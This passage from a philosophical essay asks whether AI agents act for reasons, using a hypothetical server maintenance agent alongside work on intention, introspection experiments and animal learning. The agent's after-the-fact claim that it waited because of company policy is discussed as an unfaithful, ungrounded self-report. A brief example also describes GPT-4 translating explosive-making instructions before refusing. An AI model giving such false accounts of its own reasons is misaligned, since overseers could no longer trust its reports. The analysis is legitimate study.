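The maintenance agent could meet these conditions too. Suppose a pattern of activations appeared during training when backups were running, and waiting at those times earned more reward than restarting. Training then linked the pattern to waiting because the pattern indicated backups. In the ten-line script, which also waits during backups, a programmer wrote the link.

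This account handles the stalled agent well. Butlin says that an output is an action only if the internal state causes it by the route that learning established. Training established no route from backups to endless loops. If training had rewarded looping because it kept backups safe, looping would count as an action. That seems acceptable, because looping would then be a clumsy but learned way of waiting.

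Daniel Dennett asked why learning should be required when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. One answer is that without this requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this answer unsatisfying but accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument.

His own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to assign a high probability to "panda" when its activations formed a pattern that correlated with pictures of pandas. It learned this because of the correlation, so it meets Dretske's conditions. But it isn't pursuing anything, and like a heart, it has a function without being an agent.

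Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value. On his view, something is an agent if and only if it has come to fit at least some of its outputs to its inputs through a process that involves learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive in this way if it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and if it functions to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction. AlexNet's labels had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not have learned to produce one output for the sake of a later one.

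Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows what that sensitivity can amount to. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of an error term:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. Suppose the maintenance agent has learned that restarting with no backup running is worth 1, but has not yet learned the value of waiting during a backup (so its estimate is 0), and γ is 0.9. The first time it waits until the backup ends, it gets no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Its estimate for waiting rises only because waiting led to a state in which it could restart safely.

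On Butlin's view, a system that only calculates the best plan from a complete model of its environment, supplied by a programmer, is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. A system that has learned through training remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights. A second network trained to copy the maintenance agent's choices from its logs is not an agent, even if it does the same thing as the original on every possible night. Butlin accepts this result because the effects of waiting shaped the original's training but affected the copy's only through the data.

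The verdict on the copy is hard to accept if we want to know why it waited last night. The copy would restart for the same patches and wait for the same backups, and no behavioural test could distinguish it from the original. Butlin has a principled reason for looking at history, since learning, like natural selection, can set a standard by which behaviour succeeds or fails. But he also says that his account of goals does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A system could therefore be an agent in his sense without acting in light of any consideration.

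Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict text are not agents, since their outputs during training never affect their later inputs. He noted that developers sometimes add reinforcement learning but did not say whether this makes a model an agent. A maintenance agent trained by reward on whole nights of server work would seem to qualify, because each request would change what it read next and the reward would depend on the whole sequence.

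### Outcomes that a choice depends on

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what the agent's choice depends on. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends to get the money, because he would have no wish to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

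The formal version uses a causal model made up of chance events, a decision and utilities, which are numbers for how good the results are for the agent. A policy π fixes what the agent does given what it observes, and a setting e fixes everything that is random. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O, in setting e with policy π, if three conditions hold:

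1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O and, for each variable in Y, a set of settings. The setting e belongs to the set for every variable in O.
2. There is an alternative policy π′, from a reference set of policies the agent could have followed, such that E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π′, with Y as under π). The left side is the total utility to expect from π. The right side is the total utility to expect from π′ if each variable in Y, in its own settings, takes the value it would have had under π.
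3. No smaller set of variables, and no smaller sets of settings, would satisfy condition 2.

Suppose the maintenance agent could follow either of two policies, "wait during backups" (π) or "always restart at one" (π′), and a backup is running on half of all nights. A restart at one is worth 1, a restart at two is worth 0.9, and a ruined backup is worth −9.

| | Utility with a backup running | Utility with no backup | Expected utility |
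| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait during backups | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Always restart at one | 1 − 9 = −8 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Always restart at one, but the backup survives regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the backup's survival is guaranteed, always restarting has a utility of 1 and waiting has 0.95, so condition 2 holds. Without the guarantee, always restarting has a utility of −3.5, so the condition fails, and nothing smaller would satisfy it. By following the first policy, the agent therefore intentionally causes the backup to survive on nights when one is running. Suppose the company also keeps a record of breaches of its restart policy, and the agent attaches no utility to it. Guaranteeing a clean record leaves the utility of always restarting at −3.5, so the clean record is only a side effect.

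The definition also works for the night with two jobs. If ruining the migration also carries a penalty of 9, guaranteeing the survival of either the backup or the migration alone does not make restarting attractive, but guaranteeing both does. The smallest suitable Y therefore contains both, so the agent intends to protect both, a result the difference-making test could not give.

Since observers rarely know an agent's utilities, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. It replaces condition 2 with a requirement that the agent's policy change when the outcomes in question are fixed. An engineer could install a system that lets an interrupted backup resume unharmed, tell the agent about it, and see whether the agent now restarts at one. The ten-line script would still wait, because it responds to the backup but not to the effect a restart would have on it.

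Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every intervention on the model, and if it departs from an alternative policy only for strictly higher utility. The stalled agent shows why these assumptions matter. If the backup were safe anyway, the agent would restart instead of getting caught in its loop, so the behavioural version wrongly implies that it stalled in order to protect the backup. The mistake becomes clear under another intervention, in which a monitoring program reboots the server whenever the agent stops responding. This agent would still stall and ruin the backup, whereas an optimal agent would avoid stalling.

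A further difficulty with language models is that fixing one outcome in words may change something else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But they suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have led GPT-4 to put being harmless ahead of being helpful.

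### The intentional stance

Dennett's standard is less demanding. To take the intentional stance towards something is to predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. As List quotes him, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. An engineer who assumes that the agent believes a backup is running and wants to keep the backup intact can predict that the agent will wait until the backup ends to restart, and will restart sooner if it learns that the backup has failed. If such predictions keep succeeding, Dennett sees no further question about whether the agent really has the belief and the desire.

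List finds Dennett's definition too dependent on the interpreter. For him, the stance's success is only evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. The difference matters when evidence conflicts. On the night in question, an engineer who thought the agent wanted to obey company policy would have predicted the delay just as well, but watching other nights would show that this engineer was wrong. List can also allow evidence from inside the model to overturn an interpretation that has predicted every output correctly so far, whereas under Dennett's definition, taken strictly, such an interpretation could not be wrong.

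### A thermostat and a chess computer

A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperatures and switches on the heating, and some of these proposals seem to count that state as a reason. A more serious candidate for having reasons is a chess program that searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote.

| Proposal | Thermostat | Chess program with a hand-written formula |
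| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference-making | Passes | Passes |
| Dretske, and Butlin's stricter view | Fails, because it learned nothing | Fails for the same reason |
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural version | Fails, because its policy never changes | Passes if it can take changed rules into account |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Doubtful, because there is so little to predict | Passes |
| List's version of the stance | Fails | Fails, according to List |

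The thermostat fails the behavioural version, but this is easy to miss. If someone warms the room with a second heater, the thermostat switches off, as if it had wanted a warm room and now has one. But its policy, "on below 20 degrees, off otherwise", has not changed, only the temperature has. A better test is to guarantee that a cold room will soon be warm whatever the thermostat does. The thermostat still switches the heating on. Ward and colleagues used a looser standard for GPT-4, counting any change in the meaning of its output as a change of policy. The thermostat would pass by that standard, so anyone who uses the test on a language model needs to rule out that the model is applying the same fixed rule to a different input.

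The chess program is harder to dismiss. Suppose it moves a pawn to defend its queen. If the rules changed so that the queen could not be captured, and the program searched with the new rules, it would probably play something else. Its choice therefore depended on whether the move would protect the queen. Dretske and Butlin can exclude the program only because of its history, and one that had learned by playing for reward could pass both of their tests.

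List argues that the chess program does not need to be seen as choosing, because a rule that takes each position to the next describes it equally well. He concedes in a footnote that this description may still depend on the language of choice if stating the rule requires the program's scoring formula. The program's complexity also counts against his argument, since nobody could follow millions of scored positions by hand, and List himself says that systems too complex to explain in other ways may deserve to be seen as choosing. A strong chess program probably deserves this as much as a language model agent does, though its reasons could only concern the board.

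### Whether language models believe anything

All of these proposals pick out states or outcomes, but a motivating reason is a consideration, for instance that a backup is running. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a motivating reason must be the kind of thing that could also be a good reason. The fact that a backup is running can count in favour of waiting, but a state of the agent cannot, because it is not a fact. An internal state therefore leads to a motivating reason only through its content, which is what it represents as true. If language models have no beliefs or anything like them, the maintenance agent took nothing to be true and had no consideration to act on.

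Critics of language models say that a model may be a "stochastic parrot" (a phrase List cites), whose outputs fit its inputs only statistically. The model may also tell different users contradictory things, which suggests that its words do not reflect stable internal states.

List reports a reply by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. They argue that training rewards accurate predictions, and that a system may predict better if it keeps track of how things are. People's aims, such as getting from Prague to Toronto, similarly push them towards accurate beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude only that there is a real possibility that models have beliefs, and that whether they do is largely an empirical question. List also cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found representations of places and dates inside language models that stayed stable when the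 prompts changed.

The reply counts against inferring what models lack from how they are trained. The charge of inconsistency is also weakened, because contradictory answers show that a model's words are a poor guide to its internal states, which might still be stable. But a representation of a place is a belief about it only if it guides what the system does, and information could be present in a model's activations without doing so. For the maintenance agent, the question is whether some internal state tracks running backups across many descriptions of them, and whether that same state leads the agent to wait.

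Even a belief that helps cause an action may not be the agent's reason for it. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a brute urge to turn on any radio he sees, although he sees nothing to be said for doing it. His belief that a radio is off, together with the urge, makes him turn it on. Many philosophers deny that he acts for a reason, and hold that an agent must take the consideration to count in favour of the action. But animals and young children seem to act for reasons without having the concept of counting in favour. A weaker requirement is that the agent weigh the consideration against others, as the maintenance agent does when it restarts for an urgent patch despite the backup. Quinn's man would fail this requirement if nothing could outweigh his urge, but a man with a milder urge would meet it.

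### Whether the state has to be conscious

List argues that acting freely does not require consciousness. An observer can in principle establish from outside whether a system has goals, alternatives and control, whereas consciousness is a matter of what it is like to be the system. He appeals to the philosophical zombie, an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. If zombies are conceivable, as many philosophers think, a being could choose and control its actions without feeling anything.

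List acknowledges that some philosophers think consciousness is necessary for agency, or for a state to be about anything. He sets their view aside largely because he prefers definitions that build in few assumptions. This is reasonable for his purposes, but it does not show that they are wrong. If a state can be about backups only in a conscious being, then a zombie engineer would have no belief about the backup and no consideration to act on, however well she looked after the servers.

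Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, set consciousness aside more openly. They define intentionality as a profile of behaviour and propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. Systems with a higher average would get closer supervision. They have not yet tested the scale. It may be enough for a company deciding how closely to watch its maintenance agent, but if having reasons requires experience, a high score could not show that the agent has them.

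The particular state that moves an agent probably need not be conscious at the time, which counts against one form of the requirement. A driver absorbed in conversation may brake for a red light without noticing that she has done so, and it still seems right to say that her reason for braking was that the light was red. But the driver is a conscious being who could have attended to the light, so her case does not show that something with no experiences at all could brake for the same reason. The tests above could not show this either, because a zombie driver would pass every one that the real driver passes.

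## Whether a reason must be reportable: arguments and experiments on people

A driver who brakes for a red light without noticing could probably have explained why if a passenger had asked. Some philosophers think this ability is part of what makes the red light her reason. If they are right, a machine that lacks the ability cannot act for reasons. The requirement may also exclude some human actions, because psychologists have found many situations in which people confidently give wrong explanations of what they have just done.

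### Why an agent might need to know its reasons

Much of the debate goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). Anscombe held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Someone who answers "for no particular reason" accepts the question, but someone who answers "I didn't realise I was doing that" rejects it. She also distinguished reasons from what she called mental causes. A man who knocks over a cup because a face at the window made him jump can say exactly what caused the accident, but the face was not his reason for knocking it over. So for Anscombe, an accurate report of what caused an action is not enough to give a reason for it, and the ten-line script's log message is at most such a report.

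Fileva (2013), in *A Puzzle About Knowledge in Action*, asks us to imagine someone tapping on the floor. If we ask her why and she replies that she hadn't realised she was tapping, we can't sensibly insist that we were asking about her reasons and not her awareness, because she has already told us that she had no reason. The usual explanation is that reasons guide people, whereas tics and phobias merely cause behaviour, and nobody can be guided by something she doesn't know about.

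This argument proves less than it seems to, because a driver guided by a road sign has to see the sign but doesn't need to know that it is guiding her.

Keeling (2018), in *Knowing Our Reasons*, tries to close this gap with a character called Clara. Clara reads in the newspaper that the president is in town and takes this to be good evidence, but she doesn't yet form the belief. Later she acquires a reliable sixth sense, which suddenly makes her believe it. Keeling allows that Clara might drop the belief if she came to distrust the newspaper, but argues that the newspaper still isn't her reason, because from her point of view the belief came out of nowhere. Keeling concludes that anyone who has a motivating reason, and has the concept of one, must be in a position to know that it is their reason. They need not know it, since they may never have thought about it or may not want to admit it.

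The example may not need self-knowledge, though. The sixth sense produced the belief, so a causal theory might exclude the newspaper on that ground alone.

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), requires more than knowledge. Self-conscious beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Once they do, the desire's strength can't settle the matter, and to act on the desire they have to take it as a reason. One difficulty is an example that Fileva borrows from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, in which a man asks derisive questions at talks because he enjoys humiliating the speaker. He doesn't think this is a good reason, but it is plainly his reason. Korsgaard could reply that he lets the pleasure count when he decides, whatever he thinks of it in the abstract. That seems right, but it means that taking something as a reason depends partly on what people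 do with it, and we can't infer it from what they would say.

### Stating, access and revision

These arguments support different demands, and people often run them together.

Requiring an agent to be able to state its reason is too strict. A nurse who has lost both speech and writing after a stroke may still fetch a blanket because a patient is cold, and nobody would say that she has stopped acting for reasons. She still has access to her reason, in that she knows she is fetching the blanket because the patient is cold and not, say, because her supervisor is watching. Anscombe's question and Keeling's argument both concern this access, and the ability to speak is relevant to them mainly as evidence of it.

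Being able to revise a reason is different from knowing what it is or being able to report it. In Keeling's opening scene, a shopper reaches for sunblock because she believes, from the look of the clouds, that the weekend will be sunny. A friend mentions that the forecast is for rain, and she withdraws her hand. She would have done so even if nobody had asked what her belief was based on. A dog that runs to the door at the sound of keys and wanders off when it sees a neighbour also revises, very likely without any view about what moved it. Someone with a washing compulsion, by contrast, may know what moves them to wash and still be unable to revise it.

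An agent can revise its reasons to different degrees. The maintenance agent stops waiting when the backup ends, which shows only that it keeps up with the facts. A more demanding revision would be to give backups less weight in general after learning that the company now keeps three other copies of everything. Korsgaard wants something like this second kind, carried out through reflection. Revision also overlaps with the refraining requirement, since an agent that can stop giving weight to a consideration can often refrain from acting on it. An argument that an agent must be able to revise its reasons is therefore not automatically an argument that it must be able to report them.

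### Acting on reasons one doesn't recognise

Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) contains the best-known case against requiring self-knowledge. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets off to turn him in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask about the man on his raft, Huck says that the man is white. He then feels wicked and weak. Arpaly argues that Huck protects Jim because he has come to see him as a person like himself. On her view, Huck acts for a good moral reason and deserves credit for it, although he would sincerely deny that it was a reason.

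The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had earlier read the episode as sympathy overpowering a bad conscience, with all the reasoning on the side of the conscience. The novel gives Arpaly some support, because Huck apologises to Jim for a cruel trick shortly before this scene. The apology suggests that he is responding to what Jim is owed and isn't merely too squeamish to hand him over.

Huck's case is a problem for Keeling's main argument, which assumes that people have a motivating reason only if they are prepared to regard it as a good reason. She would have to say that Jim's humanity caused Huck's lie but was not his reason for it. Huck would then deserve no more credit for the lie than for a stammer that happened to help, which is hard to believe.

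In *Knowing One's Own Motivating Reasons*, Eslami (2024) argues against what he calls a report condition by pointing to people who act on racist motives they cannot observe in themselves. We blame them, but we wouldn't blame them in the same way if a poison had caused the behaviour. Eslami infers that the hidden motives supply real motivating reasons, and suggests that a reason is the agent's own because of its connection with her character. The inference from blame is a little hasty, because we also blame people for forgetting a friend's birthday, which they don't do for a reason.

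In Ladner's *Unconscious motives and intentional action*, an unconscious motive counts as an agent's reason if he would recognise it as his reason were he self-aware and honest. Ladner imagines a Brutus who plots against Caesar to save the Republic but is also moved by unconscious envy of Caesar's fame. An honest Brutus would be ashamed of the envy, but would see that it gave him a reason to want Caesar dead. Ladner also imagines that John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln partly because he unconsciously put Lincoln in the place of his own father. If Booth found this out, he would see that it had caused the killing, but wouldn't think it had ever made sense as a reason. This distinction is useful because it allows some hidden motives to count as reasons without counting every hidden cause as one.

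Fileva draws the line elsewhere. In her main example, Jane opens a letter addressed to her younger sister, Emma, after thinking it over. Jane believes she is protecting Emma from a friend's bad influence, but mostly she is curious. When the letter turns out to be from a business partner, she is disappointed, although someone who only wanted to protect Emma would have been relieved. Fileva thinks Jane acted for reasons despite being wrong about them, and proposes four conditions:

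1. The agent has an explanation of her action in terms of reasons, which may be false.
2. The explanation makes the action intelligible.
3. She would have been deterred from acting if she had had no explanation.
4. She knows what she is doing under a basic description, such as "opening a letter".

Fileva contrasts Jane with Sigmund Freud, who clumsily swept his inkstand off his desk after his sister said it spoiled the desk's appearance. Freud later decided he had wanted her to buy him a new one. He had no explanation at the time, so Fileva says he did not act for a reason. Ladner's test seems to give the opposite answer, because an honest Freud could see why someone who wanted a new inkstand would break the old one.

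Both verdicts are awkward. Fileva accepts that if Freud had believed he was testing how sturdy the inkstand was, he would have broken it for reasons, even if he really wanted a new one. It is hard to see how a false belief could make that difference, except by showing that he moved his arm deliberately. We may therefore be able to use her account to determine whether someone acted for a reason, but not which reason. The maintenance agent's remark about company policy would satisfy her second condition, but it is much less clear that the agent meets the third, because nothing suggests that it would have hesitated without an explanation to give.

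### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

Jane and Brutus are invented, so a sceptic can doubt that people often make such mistakes. The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked directly whether it might have affected them. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also found an effect of position.

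In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related word pairs raised the average rate of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

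In an older experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which Maier had found to be no help. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

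People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Removing a passage about the baby's messy crib changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it made the extract more powerful.

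Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes. In several studies, people who had only read a description of the experiment made predictions very like the participants' own mistaken reports. Such reports can still be right. Someone who says she stopped because the light changed is probably correct, but on this view she knows it from a rule that everyone in her culture knows.

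A report is faithful if it matches how the person decided, and grounded if the same internal causes produced both the report and the behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson claim that people's reports are sometimes faithful but that introspection does not ground them. The maintenance agent's answer was neither faithful nor grounded.

The experiments show that a cue had an effect on a group, but they can't identify which people overlooked its influence. Suppose that in a version of the detergent study with 100 people in each group, 20 of those who saw the cue say "Tide", compared with 10 of those who didn't see it. About ten of the 20 said it because of the cue, and the others would have said it anyway. A woman who says she thought of Tide because her mother uses it may be one of those others and be right about her reason.

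Nisbett and Wilson similarly concede that a cue may have been necessary for an answer without being its most important cause. They also admit that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The two researchers chose situations where they expected people to make mistakes, and were themselves poor at predicting which influences would have an effect. They don't claim that people could never do better, for instance if told beforehand to watch their own thinking.

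More recently, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer each person's method from their choices, then compared it with that person's description. They conclude that people can introspect on how they choose, contrary to the usual view. This is better evidence about individuals than the detergent study. Showing that such reports are grounded as well as faithful would also require people to describe their method more accurately than an observer who had watched the same choices.

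### Choice blindness

Johansson and Hall's experiments go further, because participants explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of female faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *This is the person you selected* (2014), 308 of the 354 swaps (87%) went unnoticed. After hearing the experiment described, most people were confident they would have noticed.

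Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present this "choice blindness" as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Its advantage over the stockings experiment is that it can reveal a person's mistake without a theory about group averages. If someone praises a feature that only the swapped-in face has, that feature cannot be why he chose the other face.

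An obvious objection is that people noticed the swap and kept quiet. According to The Psychologist, Johansson answered that interviews afterwards showed the effect was real and that people hadn't merely been afraid to say something odd was going on. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two computer experiments that test the objection more directly. Each person saw 30 pairs of pictures, and in eight trials the program showed the picture they had rejected. Afterwards, people tried to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

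| | Colour photographs, 41 people | Black-and-white faces, 23 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swaps reported at the time | 185 of 328 (56%) | 110 of 184 (60%) |
| Unreported swaps that people identified later | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |

With colour photographs, choice blindness almost disappeared. Many people said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Of the ten who never mentioned a swap, eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway.

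The result for faces, which are closer to the 2005 experiment, looks much better for Johansson and Hall, but people are bad at remembering unfamiliar faces. Participants later identified only 53% of the swaps they had reported, and they wrongly picked out about 9% of the pairs that had not been swapped. If they remembered swaps they noticed silently as well as those they reported, and picked out unnoticed swaps only as often as unswapped pairs, then the 29% figure means that they had noticed roughly half of the unreported swaps. This crude estimate suggests that participants often noticed a swap without reporting it, and also often failed to notice one.

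People's pupils also widened more when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they said anything. This could reflect conscious surprise, though an earlier study attributed the same widening to mental effort in people unaware of the swap.

Whether people report a swap also depends on the social setting. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*) found that people reported swaps more often when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Suspicion may make people look harder as well as speak more freely, so this result doesn't show how many people notice swaps without reporting them. Sleight of hand is also more convincing than a computer program, so fewer people may have noticed the swaps in the original study. Members of the original group still use the method, and McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025, *I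 once was blind*) report three studies in which it changed people's religious attitudes.

People in such studies can produce plausible explanations of choices they didn't make, even if half of the participants are only playing along. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the speaker has used any information about the decision, though explanations of real choices may still be true.

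### Whether the experimenters measured reasons

This evidence does not show that people have no reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's stockings were identical, so shoppers had no grounds in quality for preferring one pair, and position could easily decide their choice. A better test of whether shoppers respond to reasons would be to put a torn pair on the right and see whether they still chose it.

In *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, Mölder (2025) interviewed the philosopher Emma Borg about her 2024 book, *Acting for Reasons*, which defends the common-sense view that adults typically act for the reasons they have. One of her arguments, taken from Jerry Fodor, is that this view predicts behaviour well. For example, after a brief phone call about a lecture, two people who may never have met turn up at the same airport at three o'clock the following Thursday. If one of them isn't there, a problem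 with the airline is a more likely explanation than a mistake in the prediction.

Borg also replies to experiments that seem to show people relying on mental shortcuts instead of reasons. A shortcut that is a blind habit does bypass reasons. But a shortcut may instead be a rule of thumb for checking some of the evidence and stopping when the answer is good enough, and people who use such a rule are responding to reasons. This reply works well against the claim that people are generally irrational, but it does little to show that they can say which evidence they used. Borg's success at the airport also doesn't require that ability, since it needs only that people act predictably on their reasons.

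Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, offers a different defence by arguing that the participants and the experimenters were talking about different things. A disease may be the reason for a cow's death, but it isn't the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, position may be the reason why a shopper chose a pair of stockings without being her reason for choosing it. Sandis suggests that position made the last pair seem smoother, and that she chose it because it seemed smoother. On this account, she was right about her reason even though she was wrong about the stockings, as Othello was wrong about Desdemona. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

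Sandis's clearest example is Professor Moody, whose moods affect his marking although he believes he marks on merit. On a bad day he finds a reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, though he might have found it imaginative on a good day. His mood explains why he finds the reference pedestrian, but he still lowers the mark because he finds it pedestrian.

This is a good account of Moody, but only one possible account of the shopper. The last pair's position may have made it seem smoother, and she may have chosen it for that reason. Or position may have influenced her choice directly, and she thought of smoothness only when the interviewer asked. She would give the same answer in both cases. An experimenter could tell them apart by having people rate each pair before choosing, or by showing the shopper a measurement that proved another pair was smoother and seeing whether she switched.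 Sandis's defence also doesn't explain why people denied any effect of position when the interviewer asked about it directly, although he reasonably wants to know the question's exact wording.

It doesn't help with choice blindness either. If a man had a reason for picking the first face and then praises the earrings on the second, he has misdescribed his reason, is playing along, or has changed his mind. So no single explanation fits all the experiments. Some participants probably reported a real consideration whose deeper cause they didn't know, and others made one up. The maintenance agent belongs with the second group, because its delay had nothing to do with the policy.

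### Never being able to report, and sometimes failing

Everyone in these experiments could talk and knew what a reason was, so the experiments can't show whether a system that could never report its reasons could still act for them. They do count against requiring a correct report every time, since a shopper would then lack a reason whenever she was mistaken about it. A more plausible requirement is a general ability to report one's reasons, even if it sometimes fails.

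Keeling's version requires people who have the concept of a motivating reason to be in a position to know their own, but exempts those who lack the concept. She thinks that a cat called Fellini can believe that someone is home for the reason that he hears the door, and that a seven-year-old can believe that Real Madrid is the best team for the reason that Ronaldo plays in it, though neither has the concept. It would be strange if learning a concept could make someone lose a reason, and Keeling's answer is that the consideration already plays a role in Fellini that would let him recognise it if he had the concept. But if that role is what matters, a consideration could also play it in a machine that can't report anything.

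A creature that explains itself badly still differs from one that never explains itself, as Fileva's third condition suggests. People often hold back from doing things they couldn't explain even to themselves, and this check can work even when the explanation they would give is wrong. A system that can't explain itself lacks this check. But the check is valuable because it leads people to reconsider and revise their reasons, and a system might be able to do that in some other way. The inability to report a reason seems a stronger ground for denying that a system can answer for its conduct than for denying that it had a reason.

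The maintenance agent is a harder case than Fellini because it answers when the engineer asks. If its answers never depend on what caused its behavior, it is as unable to report its reasons as the cat is, and only its fluent English hides this. Experiments on language models' self-reports test whether such answers depend on the real causes. Evidence that people misreport their reasons excuses the agent less than one might expect, because Nisbett and Wilson predict that people will report correctly when the true cause is both conspicuous and plausible. A running backup is both, so an engineer who had waited because of one would very probably have said so.

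## Animal learning experiments and their use on learning machines

A rat can't say why it presses a lever, so psychologists had to find a test that works without a report. If pressing the lever produces food, the rat may press because it wants food and has learned that pressing brings it. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the press by habit, because food has often followed pressing. Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, traces the idea of such habits to Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, according to which a reward strengthens the link between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. A rat that presses purely out of habit need not represent the food at all.

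While the rat is hungry and the lever works, both explanations predict that the rat will press it. Their predictions differ once the rat no longer wants the food, and the test based on this difference is called outcome devaluation.

### The rats and the sugar pellets

Adams and Dickinson reported the first such experiment in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how it went:

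1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The experimenters let some of the rats eat pellets and then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. After several rounds of this, these rats ate fewer pellets. For a comparison group, the pellets and the illness came at separate times.
3. All the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. The rats that had gone off the pellets pressed it less than the comparison group did.

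The lever must deliver no pellets in the last stage. If pellets had still arrived, the rats could have learned by trial and error that pressing now led to unpleasant food, and even a habit would have faded. Because none arrived, no rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are unpleasant. The comparison group is needed because, as *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) notes, rats press less anyway when pressing brings no food.

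To rule out a general effect of illness on pressing, Adams and Dickinson also gave their rats a second food that arrived whether or not they pressed. Rats pressed less when the experimenters had paired illness with the food they worked for than when they had paired it with the free food.

A year later Adams found that the result depends on practice. He let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing and others 500, and then devalued the food. The rats with 100 rewards pressed less, but those with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good, which suggests that a goal-directed action had turned into a habit. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports that experimenters have reproduced this pattern repeatedly. But the change is gradual, and according to *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, both goal-directed and habitual control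 are present early and late in training.

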